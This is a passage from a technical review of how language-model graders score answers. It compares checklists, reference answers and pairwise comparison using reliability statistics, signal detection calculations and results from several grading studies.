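where K is the number of items, pⱼ the share of answers that get a yes on item j, and s² the variance of the answers' total scores. It is high when answers that do well on one item also tend to do well on the others.

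Zhu calculated a KR-20 of 0.5223 from Haiku's verdicts. The correct verdicts gave 0.5231, so a perfect grader would have looked no more reliable than Haiku. In simulations that held Haiku's overall error rate constant, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. KR-20 mainly reflects the answers and the items, and no calculation from one grader's verdicts alone can isolate that grader's mistakes.

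Errors that occur together can raise KR-20. Independent errors at Haiku's rates would have lowered it to about 0.47, but Haiku's errors clustered within particular answers and questions, which raised it to 0.52. A grader that ignored the items and gave ten yeses to every confident answer and ten noes to every hesitant one would have a KR-20 of 1.

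## Controlled comparisons of checklists, reference answers and plain verdicts

Switching from a plain verdict to a checklist changes several things at once. The grader gets new information about the right answer and makes many small judgements instead of one, and a program may make the final decision. To find out which change matters, researchers have to keep the answers and graders the same and vary only the scoring standard.

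The evidence so far suggests that a checklist helps mainly by giving the grader the solution. If so, it should add little when the grader already has a full answer key and help most on questions with no single key. Experiments support this prediction for short answers with one right result, but several contradict it for longer answers and for partial credit.

### Removing parts of an exam rubric

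Lin took 24 open-ended questions in eight subjects, including Chinese and physics, from three Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort, answered every question. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times, using rubrics that a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had extracted from the exam boards' documents.

With the full rubric, the choice of grader hardly mattered. Raising Luna's effort from low to high raised the score of its own answers from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks, but raising a grader's effort changed the average mark it gave by at most 0.006. As a check, Lin had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 grade the same answers. Their marks differed from the cheap graders' average by 0.030 to 0.039 per answer, about as much as the cheap graders' marks differed from one another's.

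Lin measures reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC). Marks vary because the answers differ, because some graders are more generous overall, and because graders disagree about particular answers or mark them inconsistently. If V is the variance from each source, then

ICC = V(answers) / (V(answers) + V(graders) + V(rest)).

The ICC can fall even when graders disagree no more than before, because it also depends on how much marks vary between answers. Suppose the graders' disagreements have a variance of 0.002. If the marks for different answers have a standard deviation of 0.22, the ICC is 0.048 / 0.050 = 0.96. If the standard deviation is only 0.043, the ICC is 0.00185 / 0.00385 = 0.48. Lin found an ICC of 0.466 on six questions, mostly writing tasks, for which the exam boards publish no criteria, compared with 0.94 or more on the other questions. On those six, the graders gave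 every answer nearly the same mark, and their marks for the same answer were no further apart than usual.

Lin also removed parts of the rubric from twelve questions with detailed criteria, because comparing different questions can't show what a rubric contributes. The same six graders marked the same answers again, once with only the official answer and once with neither the official answer nor the criteria. The last column shows how much of the original spread between answers remained, as a median over the five questions where the answers differed clearly.

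| What the grader saw | ICC | Change in average mark | Spread between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 | 68% |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference to reliability, but removing the official answer as well made the graders more generous and less consistent. The narrower spread of scores explains only part of the fall in the intraclass correlation (ICC). If the spread had shrunk to 68% of its earlier size on every question and the disagreements had stayed the same, the ICC would have been about 0.77. It fell below that, so the graders must also have disagreed more.

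Without the official answer, reasoning effort also began to matter, since the grader had to solve the question itself. Luna's marks differed from the full-rubric average by 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

Losing the key did no harm on questions the graders could work out themselves. The spread between answers was 108% of its original value on a maths question and 102% on a civics question, but fell to 30–36% on questions the graders could only check against the key. No Free Labels likewise found that references helped most on questions the grader couldn't answer. Luna could probably grade the lease question without a key, but a grader that overlooks the April start date could not.

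Kumar and colleagues saw a similar overlap on 500 short factual answers, where background facts didn't help a grader that already had the reference answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 85.2% with a passage of background facts, 91.9% with the reference answer, and about 90% with both.

No human marked the answers in Lin's comparison, so the ICC measures the graders' agreement, not their accuracy. The comparison covers twelve questions with one round of grading, and three of the questions are essays for which the exam board publishes no official answer. The graders are small only relative to frontier models, and Lin leaves open how much weaker a grader could be and still apply a rubric.

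For questions with an official answer, Lin also never tested the criteria without that answer. The experiment shows that an official answer can make criteria redundant, but not whether good criteria can replace an official answer, as a small grader using a RocketEval checklist needs them to.

### The same items, together or one at a time

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, recommend a single rubric in a single request as the default. Their graders were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the mini versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested them on four sets of material that experts had already scored:

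- PERSUADE: 235 argumentative essays by school students.
- HarmBench: 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests, scored by how far each reply complies.
- BioTAQ: 48 answers to specialised biology questions.
- TwistDNA: AI agents' attempts to order DNA sequences from a supplier.

Each BioTAQ question comes with an expert list of 1 to 22 items, worth a point each. Under the single-rubric method, the grader read the whole list and gave a total. Under the list-of-items method, it judged one item per request and a program added up the points. Dev and colleagues applied the same two methods to TwistDNA. The table shows the average distance from the experts' score as a percentage of the scale.

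| Grader | BioTAQ, single rubric | BioTAQ, separate items | TwistDNA, single rubric | TwistDNA, separate items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 6.0% | 8.1% |

On the biology questions, separate items helped the three cheaper graders and slightly hurt the two larger ones. With only 48 answers, most of these differences are within the margin of error, except Haiku's 11-point improvement. On TwistDNA, separate items made all five graders worse.

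The BioTAQ graders had the experts' items under both methods, so these figures, which are sometimes read as evidence against checklists, measure only what splitting the work adds once the grader has that information. Splitting the work helps a weak grader somewhat when there are many items to track, and helps a strong one little or not at all.

Dev and colleagues' most prominent result is that the single-rubric method cut the error by 9 to 25 percentage points. They compared it with weaker graders, GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA and an older open model called Prometheus on HarmBench, and these also used a single rubric. The reduction therefore measures the benefit of a better model, not of a simpler rubric.

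A third method, criteria decomposition, does use a more elaborate standard. OpenAI's o4-mini split the general rubric for the essays and the harmful requests into a hierarchy of criteria and sub-criteria, and an optimiser chose their weights using synthetic answers. On the essays, GPT-4.1's error hardly changed (13.4% to 13.6%), while GPT-4o mini's rose from 12.9% to 16.7%. On HarmBench, the error rose by at least 70% for every grader, and GPT-4.1's went from 9.8% to 23.5%. Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights fitted the synthetic answers too closely. The sub-criteria also came from the original rubric, so they gave the graders more judgements to make without adding any information about what a good answer contains.

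Extra instructions can also change how strict a grader is without making it more accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, ten reasoning models judged 600 question-answer pairs. More detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points but seldom changed accuracy. A lower average mark after adding criteria therefore does not by itself show that the criteria made the grading more accurate.

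### Checklists written without a reference answer

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, compared checklists with no checklist for eight graders. One was GPT-4o and the others were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways:

- from a basic prompt asking for precise yes/no items
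- with half as many items
- with one and a half times as many
- with a round of self-criticism and rewriting
- with an instruction to consider the expected answer
- with the instructions from TICK, the earlier method that writes items for each request.

GPT-4o always worked from the user's request, without a reference answer. The graders answered the checklist items and then gave their own overall verdict, which could still depart from their item answers. RocketEval avoids this by having a program combine the item answers. When the graders had no checklist, they explained their reasoning before giving a verdict.

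When choosing the better of two answers, six of the eight graders did worst without a checklist. The exceptions were GPT-4o, which did worst with the self-criticised checklists, and Qwen2.5 7B, which did worst with the short ones. The gains for small graders were slight, though, and no way of writing the checklist was best for all of them.

When the graders scored single answers from 1 to 5, the kind of checklist mattered more than whether they used one. At least seven of the eight graders did better with one kind of checklist than with no checklist, and worse with another kind.

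Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using checklists only when a grader was unsure. They asked for ten plain judgements of each case and used the checklist if the variation among them reached a set threshold. For example, if seven judgements favour one answer and three the other, a threshold of three or lower triggers the checklist. When graders compared pairs of answers, this method produced statistically significant gains in 20 of 48 combinations of grader and checklist type, all of them with GPT-4o, Gemma 2 9B or the two Qwen models. When graders scored single answers, it produced no significant gains in any of the 48 combinations.

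The result for single scores is weak evidence that checklists don't help. The data set has only 250 answers, and the three experts who scored them agreed poorly, with correlations of 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones. This disagreement limits how closely any grader can match their scores.

A checklist item can be reasonable even if it lowers agreement with human scores. Furuhashi and colleagues removed items one at a time and examined those whose removal brought Qwen2.5 7B closest to the human scores. They judged more than 85% of these items to be reasonable, and most overlapped with criteria that people had written for the same tasks.

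Telling GPT-4o to consider the expected answer when it writes a checklist comes closest to testing whether checklists work by giving the grader the solution. For the derivative of 2x² + 5x, the basic prompt produced an item on whether the response applied the power rule correctly. With the extra instruction, GPT-4o wrote an item on whether the response reached 4x + 5, which a grader can check without doing any calculus.

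On single scores, checklists of this kind were the best for Llama 3.1 8B but the worst for Gemma 2 9B. If supplying solutions were all that mattered, they should have helped small graders most. However, few of the questions had a solution to supply. The researchers judged that good answers would converge for only 10 of 85 sampled pairs and 7 of the 50 scoring tasks. For the rest, "considering the expected answer" mostly meant guessing what a good reply might mention.

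### When items help beside a full key

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a checklist can add something to a reference answer. The graders always had the reference answer and labeled each candidate answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

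Zhang tested three ways for a grader to compare an answer with a reference. The grader could judge the answer as a whole, guided by a list of general qualities; split the answer into claims and look for each in the reference; or split the reference into claims and look for each in the answer. The third method amounts to writing a checklist from the reference and applying it in the same reply. The table shows accuracy on 400 answers from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions whose reference answers cover several readings.

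| Grader | Answer as a whole | Claims from the answer | Claims from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8% | 55.0% | 86.8% |

Listing the reference answer's claims improved accuracy by 12.5 to 21.3 points over judging the answer as a whole, and used 28–29% more tokens. The grader had the same reference answer in both cases, so access to it can't explain the gain.

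One question concerns the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution. An answer gave the date of its ratification, 6 December 1865, while the reference also covered its passage. A grader that checks each claim in the answer finds the date in the reference and has no prompt to look for anything else, whereas one that checks each claim in the reference finds that the answer omits the amendment's passage. The gain comes from making the grader look for each required part rather than from small judgements as such, since splitting the answer into claims made graders worse than judging it as a whole.

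The test favours this method, though, because the labels depend on exactly what the method checks. Zhang made the complete answers by copying the reference and the incomplete ones by keeping the first half of its list of answers. Zhang relabelled a sample of 60 answers by hand and changed nine of the incomplete ones to supported, including the one about the amendment. With the new labels, listing the reference's claims came last for all three graders, by one or two answers.

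The method also became too strict on model-written answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each answered 50 of the questions, and the graders that listed the reference's claims accepted only 16–38% of the full answers as complete. Some of those answers probably did omit part of the reference, but the pattern resembles the one with the generated security checklists, where good reports failed for leaving out optional advice. A long reference answer contains details that not every good answer needs, and turning each detail into a checklist item makes it compulsory.

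In Zhang's other data sets, how much checking separate items helped depended on the kind of mistake. On questions that ask for a list of names or things, graders that judged the whole answer were already at least 99% accurate, so there was little room to improve. On questions about common misconceptions, where the wrong answers contradict the reference, all the methods scored between 93% and 99%. The lease answer is more like these wrong answers, because it gives 10,500 where the key gives 7,875 and a grader with the key only has to notice the conflict.

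This may also explain why Lin found criteria redundant while Zhang found items useful. A short official answer has few parts to overlook. Lin's measure also couldn't detect omissions that all the graders missed, but marks were slightly higher without the criteria, as they would be if graders were missing omissions.

### Partial credit

A reference answer shows what a complete answer looks like, but not how much credit a partial one deserves. Three studies of partial credit found that written criteria helped even when the grader also had a reference answer. *RefGrader* (2025) compared ways of grading competition proofs and found that the reference solution and the rubric each improved the grades significantly. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as graders, found that agreement with people required both a reference answer and a description of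 each score. Step-by-step reasoning helped less once the grader had detailed criteria.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) separates the effects of reference solutions and marking schemes more clearly. Without either, the grader overscored weak proofs, which experts had scored 0 to 2, by an average of 1.7 points. The researchers then gave OpenAI's o3 the reference solution and a different marking scheme from the one the human experts had used. Its grades moved further from the experts', even when the new scheme came from the same model and prompt as the original.

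o3 still had the same reference solution as an example of a correct proof, but it no longer had the experts' division of the marks. Two sensible marking schemes can award different marks for the same unfinished argument, and a grader can't tell from the solution which scheme an examiner chose.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) shows that partial credit is hard to judge even with a reference answer and definitions of the labels. Qwen2.5 72B had both for every answer when it graded school students' short science answers. With two labels, correct and incorrect, it agreed with the human label 76% of the time (kappa 0.51). With five labels, which separate partly correct answers from contradictory and irrelevant ones, agreement fell to 57% and kappa to 0.34.

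Some of that fall is inevitable, because more labels leave more ways to be wrong. But the grader most often confused "correct" and "partially correct", and it also tended to give irrelevant answers partial credit. The prompt always contained both the reference and the definitions, so the experiment can't show how much either contributed.

Deng and colleagues also ran the grader ten times on each answer and passed the answer to a person if too few runs agreed. On the two-label task, requiring more runs to agree raised accuracy on the answers left to the grader from 77.4% to 81.1%, with people grading the other 14%. On the five-label task, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.1%, but people had to grade 46% of the answers.

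Showing a grader the full reference answer can also lead it to credit a student with an answer the student never gave. In one test, the researchers replaced students' answers with fixed phrases such as the single word "solution". The grader rejected more than 90% of these, but in some of the cases it accepted, it had reconstructed a correct answer from the reference and attributed it to the student. RocketEval's small graders are not given the reference answer. A checklist item that names a figure might cause the same mistake, but it gives the grader less material from which to reconstruct an answer.

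### Keys that leave out correct answers

FactForm, the grader that looks up general-knowledge questions in Wikipedia, allows another test of whether information or structure does the work. Feng and colleagues combined two changes to ordinary grading against a list of reference answers. One is the factual note from Wikipedia. The other is a fixed form with five fields:

- whether the answer commits to one thing
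- how it relates to the references
- whether the note supports it
- whether the grader believes it
- whether it contains a serious factual error.

A program turns the choices into a score. The form is the same for every question, so it can't supply any solutions.

The researchers tested each change with and without the other, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the grader. Balanced error is the average of the credit withheld from correct answers and the credit given to wrong ones, so lower is better.

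| What the grader had besides the reference list | Balanced error |
|---|---|
| Nothing, correct-or-incorrect verdict | 0.112 |
| Note and the form's rules, but not the form | 0.092 |
| Form only | 0.087 |
| Note and form | 0.077 |

Adding the form to the note lowered the error from 0.092 to 0.077. The grader without the form already had the same information and grading rules, so the gain comes from filling in the fields one by one and letting a program compute the score.

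Nearly all of FactForm's advantage comes from answers that the original reference-based labels had marked incorrect, many of which were factually correct. Its balanced error on these answers was 0.156, compared with 0.316 to 0.346 for language models that saw only the references. The plain correct-or-incorrect grader did better on answers that the original labels had marked correct, with an error of 0.192 against FactForm's 0.244. Feng and colleagues conclude that matching is hard to improve on when the reference list is complete and up to date.

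FactForm's advantage also depends on the model that does the grading. With GPT-6.1 Terra instead of DeepSeek, its balanced error was no lower than that of the ordinary graders. FactForm costs more too, at about $0.0034 per answer compared with $0.0008.

### Questions without a single right answer

Much of the evidence suggests that checklists don't help most on open-ended questions. They should if their value lies in what they tell the grader, because no key can cover every acceptable answer to such questions. But the essay criteria in the RAND report left the error unchanged or increased it, and Furuhashi and colleagues found no dependable gain on scoring tasks that were mostly open-ended. Lin's graders placed the six models' essays within 0.04 of one another whether the graders had a rubric with as many as 26 levels or no guidance. The essays may have been equally good, but without human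 markers there is no way to tell.

By contrast, the hand-written checklist for security reports caught every flawed report. A good report could take many forms, but it had to mention two particular problems, which the checklist named. Essay criteria such as "develops a point of view" contain no such facts, so the grader still has to judge the quality of the writing without help.

A checklist that names only the required facts also avoids the harm that Kumar and colleagues found when a reference is one of many acceptable answers, because an item that requires one essential fact lets the rest of the answer vary.

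A checklist can help on an open-ended question if its writer knows what every good answer must include. That is easy to know for a cloud system with two planted faults, but it may be a matter of opinion for a financial analyst's question. Samaya's experts, for example, wrote checklists that differed from one another.

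## Comparing two answers instead of judging one

Unlike grading with a checklist or an answer key, pairwise comparison doesn't require someone who knows the answer. A grader whose verdicts on whole answers are nearly worthless may still pick the better of two, because if it overrates answers, it will overrate both.

### Why leniency cancels

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily the observer says yes. To apply it to grading, suppose each answer gives the grader an impression of correctness, which can be written as a number. Impressions of wrong answers vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of correct answers vary around d with the same spread. The grader passes every answer whose impression is above a cut-off c. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution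 below z, then

false pass rate = 1 − Φ(c)

pass rate on correct answers = 1 − Φ(c − d).

A lenient grader has a low cut-off. When d = 1, correct answers look better than wrong ones by one standard deviation. A grader that then passes 90% of wrong answers has a cut-off of −1.28 and passes 98.9% of correct ones. Its balanced accuracy is (98.9% + 10%) / 2 ≈ 54%, about the same as the lenient grader's in the earlier worked table.

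Now show the same grader one correct and one wrong answer and let it pick the one with the better impression. The cut-off no longer matters. The difference between two independent impressions has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so

chance of picking the correct answer = Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.71) ≈ 76%.

Only part of this 22-point gain comes from cancelling the leniency. With a cut-off of 0.5, halfway between the two groups, single verdicts would have a balanced accuracy of 69%, which accounts for 15 points. The other 7 points arise because judging a pair is easier, since the grader has two impressions to go on and exactly one answer is correct. Someone with enough labelled answers to find a good cut-off could therefore get about two thirds of the gain without comparing answers, if the grader gives scores and not just a yes or no.

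| Gap between correct and wrong answers (d) | Lenient verdict (passes 90% of wrong answers) | Verdict with the best cut-off | Choice between two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 54% | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 55% | 84% | 92% |

The calculation assumes that impressions follow normal distributions with equal spread, that the two impressions in a pair are independent, and that the order of the answers has no effect. The two impressions are probably correlated, since a confusing question may make both answers look worse. Comparing the answers cancels this shared effect, which makes a correct choice more likely. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a correct choice at d = 1 rises from 76% to 84%.

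Comparing two answers doesn't make up for what the grader doesn't know. If d is 0, the grader can only guess in either format. The gap d can even be negative. For example, a grader that overlooks the April start date in the lease question would prefer the invented wrong answer.

### Separate scores and direct choices

*PersEvalBench* (2026) tests both formats on the same 403 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response appropriately uses what a chatbot knows about the user and the other doesn't. When five graders scored each response alone from 1 to 5, the better response got the higher score in 63.0% of pairs. When they saw both responses together, they chose the better one 89.0% of the time, averaged over both orders of presentation.

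The difference comes mostly from ties. The separate scores were equal in 35.9% of pairs, and the worse response scored higher in only about 1%. Counting each tie as half correct raises the accuracy of separate scores to 81%, about 8 points below direct comparison. A five-point scale is too coarse to capture many of these differences, and a lenient grader uses only the top few values.

A grader that has to choose between two answers may also base its choice on differences that don't matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features that graders favor but that are unrelated to quality. These reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences, but only 9% of preferences based on separate scores.

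The signal detection model suggests a reason. Suppose a confident style improves the grader's impression of every wrong answer by half a standard deviation. With d = 1, the chance of choosing the correct answer in a pairwise comparison falls from 76% to 64%. The lenient grader's balanced accuracy falls only from 54% to 51%, because it was already passing nearly everything. Separate scores may therefore be stable partly because they respond little to any difference between answers, including real ones. Still, a model trained on pairwise choices is likely to learn whatever style the grader rates more highly.

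### Three forms of comparison

The invented lease answer and a correct one both total the payments at $21,000 and give an annual expense of $10,500. The invented answer then charges the whole $10,500 to 2023, while the correct one charges nine twelfths of it. A grader that sees both no longer has to detect a missing step. It only has to choose between twelve months and nine, and the start date in the question settles that. In the signal detection model, seeing both answers increases d as well as removing the cut-off. The comparison doesn't help in this way if both answers leave out the nine months.

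**Comparing a candidate with a reference answer** is grading with a key, as described in earlier sections. The grader checks whether the candidate agrees with the reference rather than picking a winner. The lease answer fails because its expense doesn't match the reference.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) graded answers about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories by comparing each one with a known correct answer and a known incorrect one. Training a model to sound warmer raised the chance of a wrong answer by about 7 percentage points on average. In the grading prompt, GPT-4o plays a teacher marking a quiz and receives the question, the student's answer, the correct answer and an incorrect one. It should pass an answer if any part of it agrees with the correct answer, and fail it only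 if it agrees with the incorrect answer or directly contradicts the correct one.

The incorrect answer was useful because the study also tested whether models repeat users' mistakes. In those tests, the user's message suggested a wrong answer from the same data sets. A model that accepted the suggestion would probably repeat that error, and GPT-4o could detect it.

Two of the researchers graded 235 answers by the same rules and agreed on 95.7% of them. GPT-4o, which is not a small grader, agreed with one researcher on 90.2% of the answers and with the other on 86.0%. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't run the prompt without the incorrect answer, so the study doesn't show how much including it helped.

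For the lease question, the invented answer can serve as the known wrong answer. A candidate that also gives 10,500 and 7,500 clearly fails. A candidate that charges ten months instead of nine gives an expense of 8,750, which matches neither the known wrong answer nor the correct one. It fails because it contradicts the correct answer.

The rules are ambiguous when an answer is partly right. If a candidate gives the correct expense of 7,875 and then subtracts incorrectly, one part agrees with the correct answer and another contradicts it, so the rules support either verdict. The rules suit short facts, which a long, chatty answer either contains or doesn't. For a calculation, the prompt should specify that every required figure has to match.

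### The pairwise results of No Free Labels

The five graders that judged single answers for Krumdick and colleagues also judged 604 pairs of answers, 442 of them on finance questions. Each pair had one correct and one wrong answer, from two different models. The table shows the graders' agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa).

| Grader | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
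|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
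| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

On questions they had answered correctly themselves, all five graders agreed with the experts more when comparing two answers than when judging one, even without a reference. Qwen's kappa was 0.65 on pairs and 0.31 on single answers, and GPT-4o's were 0.78 and 0.46.

Comparison helped much less on questions the graders had got wrong. GPT-4o scored 0.30 and Qwen 0.21, both somewhat better than on single answers. Phi-4 scored −0.08 with a margin of error of 0.09, so its choices were no better than guesses, as the model predicts for a grader with d near 0.

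Using each grader's own answer as the reference raised kappa for all five graders on questions they had got right. On questions they had got wrong, it lowered kappa for four and left Phi-4's unchanged. A wrong reference favours whichever answer shares its mistake, so the error doesn't cancel out when two answers are compared.

These results don't show that comparison is the better method in general. Krumdick and colleagues warn that different models often produce answers of very different quality, which makes the choice fairly easy. Even a program that picked the answer sharing more wording with the human reference, as scored by the standard METEOR measure, reached a kappa of 0.28. Each pair also contained exactly one correct answer, which a grader in ordinary use can't count on.

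### Pairs that are hard to tell apart

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) made the choice harder by taking both answers in each pair from the same model, so they have much the same style. The researchers asked GPT-4o difficult questions several times each and kept the questions it answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. This gave 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, covering general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

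Graders saw each pair in both orders, and a grader that changed its choice got no credit for that pair. GPT-4o scored 50.9% when it chose straight away and 56.6% when it first wrote its own answer. With the second prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.9%, GPT-4o mini 50.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, scored 70.6% at low effort and 80.9% at high effort, so some small models could pick the better answer in many of these pairs if they reasoned for long enough.

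Overall, models were about as good at choosing between answers as at solving the questions. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.6%, both within about two points of their scores as graders. But the gap between grading and solving varied by subject. On maths, GPT-4o chose correctly in 75.0% of pairs but solved only 58.9% of the questions. On coding, where two programs can look equally sound when only one works, it chose correctly in 59.5% of pairs and solved 73.8% of the questions. The three other models that Tan and colleagues tested in both roles also graded maths better than they solved it, and coding worse.

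A small model can improve at this with training. Skywork's reward model, which is based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on human preferences, scored 62.3%, compared with 40.9% for the original model. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, however. The original model lost credit whenever the order of the answers changed its choice, which can't happen with the reward model because it rates each answer separately and the higher rating wins.

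In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used pairs that strong models can hardly tell apart. Each of the 92 pairs contains two proposals for AI safety research, and the right choice is the one an experienced researcher clearly preferred. Baig et al. estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices about 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly in 60% of pairs, and nearly all the other models scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing.

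Fable 5 did almost as well, at 58%, when it scored each proposal alone on a scale from 1 to 5 with two decimal places. This fits the model, because comparison adds little when d is small, and a scale with decimals rarely produces the ties that hurt separate scores in *PersEvalBench*.

Some of Fable 5's errors suggest a negative gap. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals responded to different research questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals responded to the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but a grader that favors the wrong quality will choose wrongly with some consistency, and comparing two answers can't correct that.

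### Matched true and false statements

In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to recognise false mathematical statements. They took statements from research papers and made a false copy of each that differed as little as possible from the original, for example by reversing an inequality. They trained the model on 3,026 such pairs, rewarding it for each correct verdict of true or false.

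The base model, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to reason, had a pairwise score of 48% on 200 new pairs, and further training raised it to 64%. Despite its name, this score appears to come from judging the two statements in each pair separately. The model earned a full point if it called only the corrupted statement false, and half a point if it gave both the same verdict.

Scored this way, pairs add nothing to the single verdicts. If every statement gets a verdict, then

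pairwise score = ½ + ½ × (share of false statements rejected − share of true statements rejected),

which is the balanced accuracy. The trained model rejected 79.0% of the false statements and 51.5% of the true ones, so the formula gives 63.75%, exactly the balanced accuracy that Cheng and colleagues report. The pairwise score differs slightly because one statement got no usable verdict.

Euston therefore shows that training can improve a small grader, but it doesn't show that comparison can. Part of the improvement in single verdicts came from reaching a verdict at all, since the base model ran out of space before doing so on 38% of the statements. Under the signal detection model, the two rejection rates imply a d of about 0.77, so a grader shown both statements should pick the false one about 71% of the time. Cheng and colleagues don't report such a test.

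The trained model gave the two statements different verdicts in 41% of pairs and was right in 84.1% of those. Much of that accuracy follows from the rejection rates. If the two verdicts in a pair were independent, they would differ in 49% of pairs, and the model would be right in 78% of those.

A test with matched pairs also doesn't show what happens when errors are rare. If 1% of the statements in a collection are false, only about 1.5% of the statements Euston rejects will be false.

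### Order effects and the swap test

The swap test, the usual check for graders that favour one position, shows the grader each pair in both orders. Krumdick and colleagues also used it. In PersEvalBench, graders chose the same response both times in 90.5% of pairs. In TASTE, swapping the order of the proposals changed the probability a model gave its preferred one by up to 25 percentage points, and models with larger changes tended to be less accurate.

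Researchers differ in how they treat inconsistent choices, and this can change a grader's score a great deal. Suppose the earlier grader with d = 1 sees each pair in both orders, and coming first improves its impression of an answer by one standard deviation. If its impressions are otherwise the same both times, it picks the correct answer in both orders in 50% of pairs, the wrong one in both orders in 8%, and whichever answer comes first in the other 42%.

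| How the study treats an inconsistent choice | Score of this grader |
|---|---|
| Averages the two orders, as in PersEvalBench | 71% |
| Counts it as wrong, as in JudgeBench | 50% |
| Leaves it out | 86% |

A grader that guessed separately for each order of the two answers would be right both times in only 25% of pairs, so a JudgeBench score below 50% can still be better than guessing. Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 40.9%, may have some ability to pick the better answer but be strongly influenced by the order.

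The swap test doubles the number of comparisons and catches only errors that depend on the order of the answers. A grader that overlooks the April start date will pick the invented lease answer both times, and the test will miss the error because the two verdicts agree.

### Two wrong answers and too many pairs

Tests of pairwise grading nearly always use pairs with exactly one correct answer, but in practice both answers are often wrong. If a model answers 40% of questions correctly and its two attempts at a question are independent, both are wrong 36% of the time and exactly one is right 48% of the time. Attempts at the same question are usually correlated, which makes two wrong answers even more common.

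In this example, a grader that picks the correct answer from 76% of the mixed pairs raises the share of correct answers from 40% to about 52%. That is useful for choosing which answer to show a user, but 48% of the chosen answers are still wrong, and the comparison doesn't show which ones. A "both bad" option would help, but the grader would have to judge each answer against a standard to use it, which brings back the problem of a lenient cut-off.

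The number of comparisons is another obstacle. Comparing every pair among a hundred models takes 4,950 comparisons per question, or 9,900 requests with the swap test. *SCAN* (2025), an evaluation method designed for many models, rejects pairwise grading for this reason, although the paper says comparison is usually more reliable. Comparing every model with one fixed opponent takes only 200 requests, but the ranking then depends on the developer's choice of opponent.

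### From a comparison to a pass mark

A ranking doesn't show which answers are correct. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which studies the grading of students' maths solutions, lists several uses that need calibrated scores for single answers, including feedback to students and rewards for training. A student who leaves out the nine months needs to know that the answer is wrong, even if every classmate did worse.

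In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a grader, based on Qwen3-8B, that reads two solutions together and rates each separately, giving −2 or −1 to a solution it judges incorrect and 1 or 2 to one it judges correct. The reward depends only on the difference between the two ratings. If the grader rates a wrong solution 1 and a correct one 2, it earns part of the reward for getting the order right, even though it has called both solutions correct. Training on differences alone therefore doesn't teach a grader where the pass mark is.

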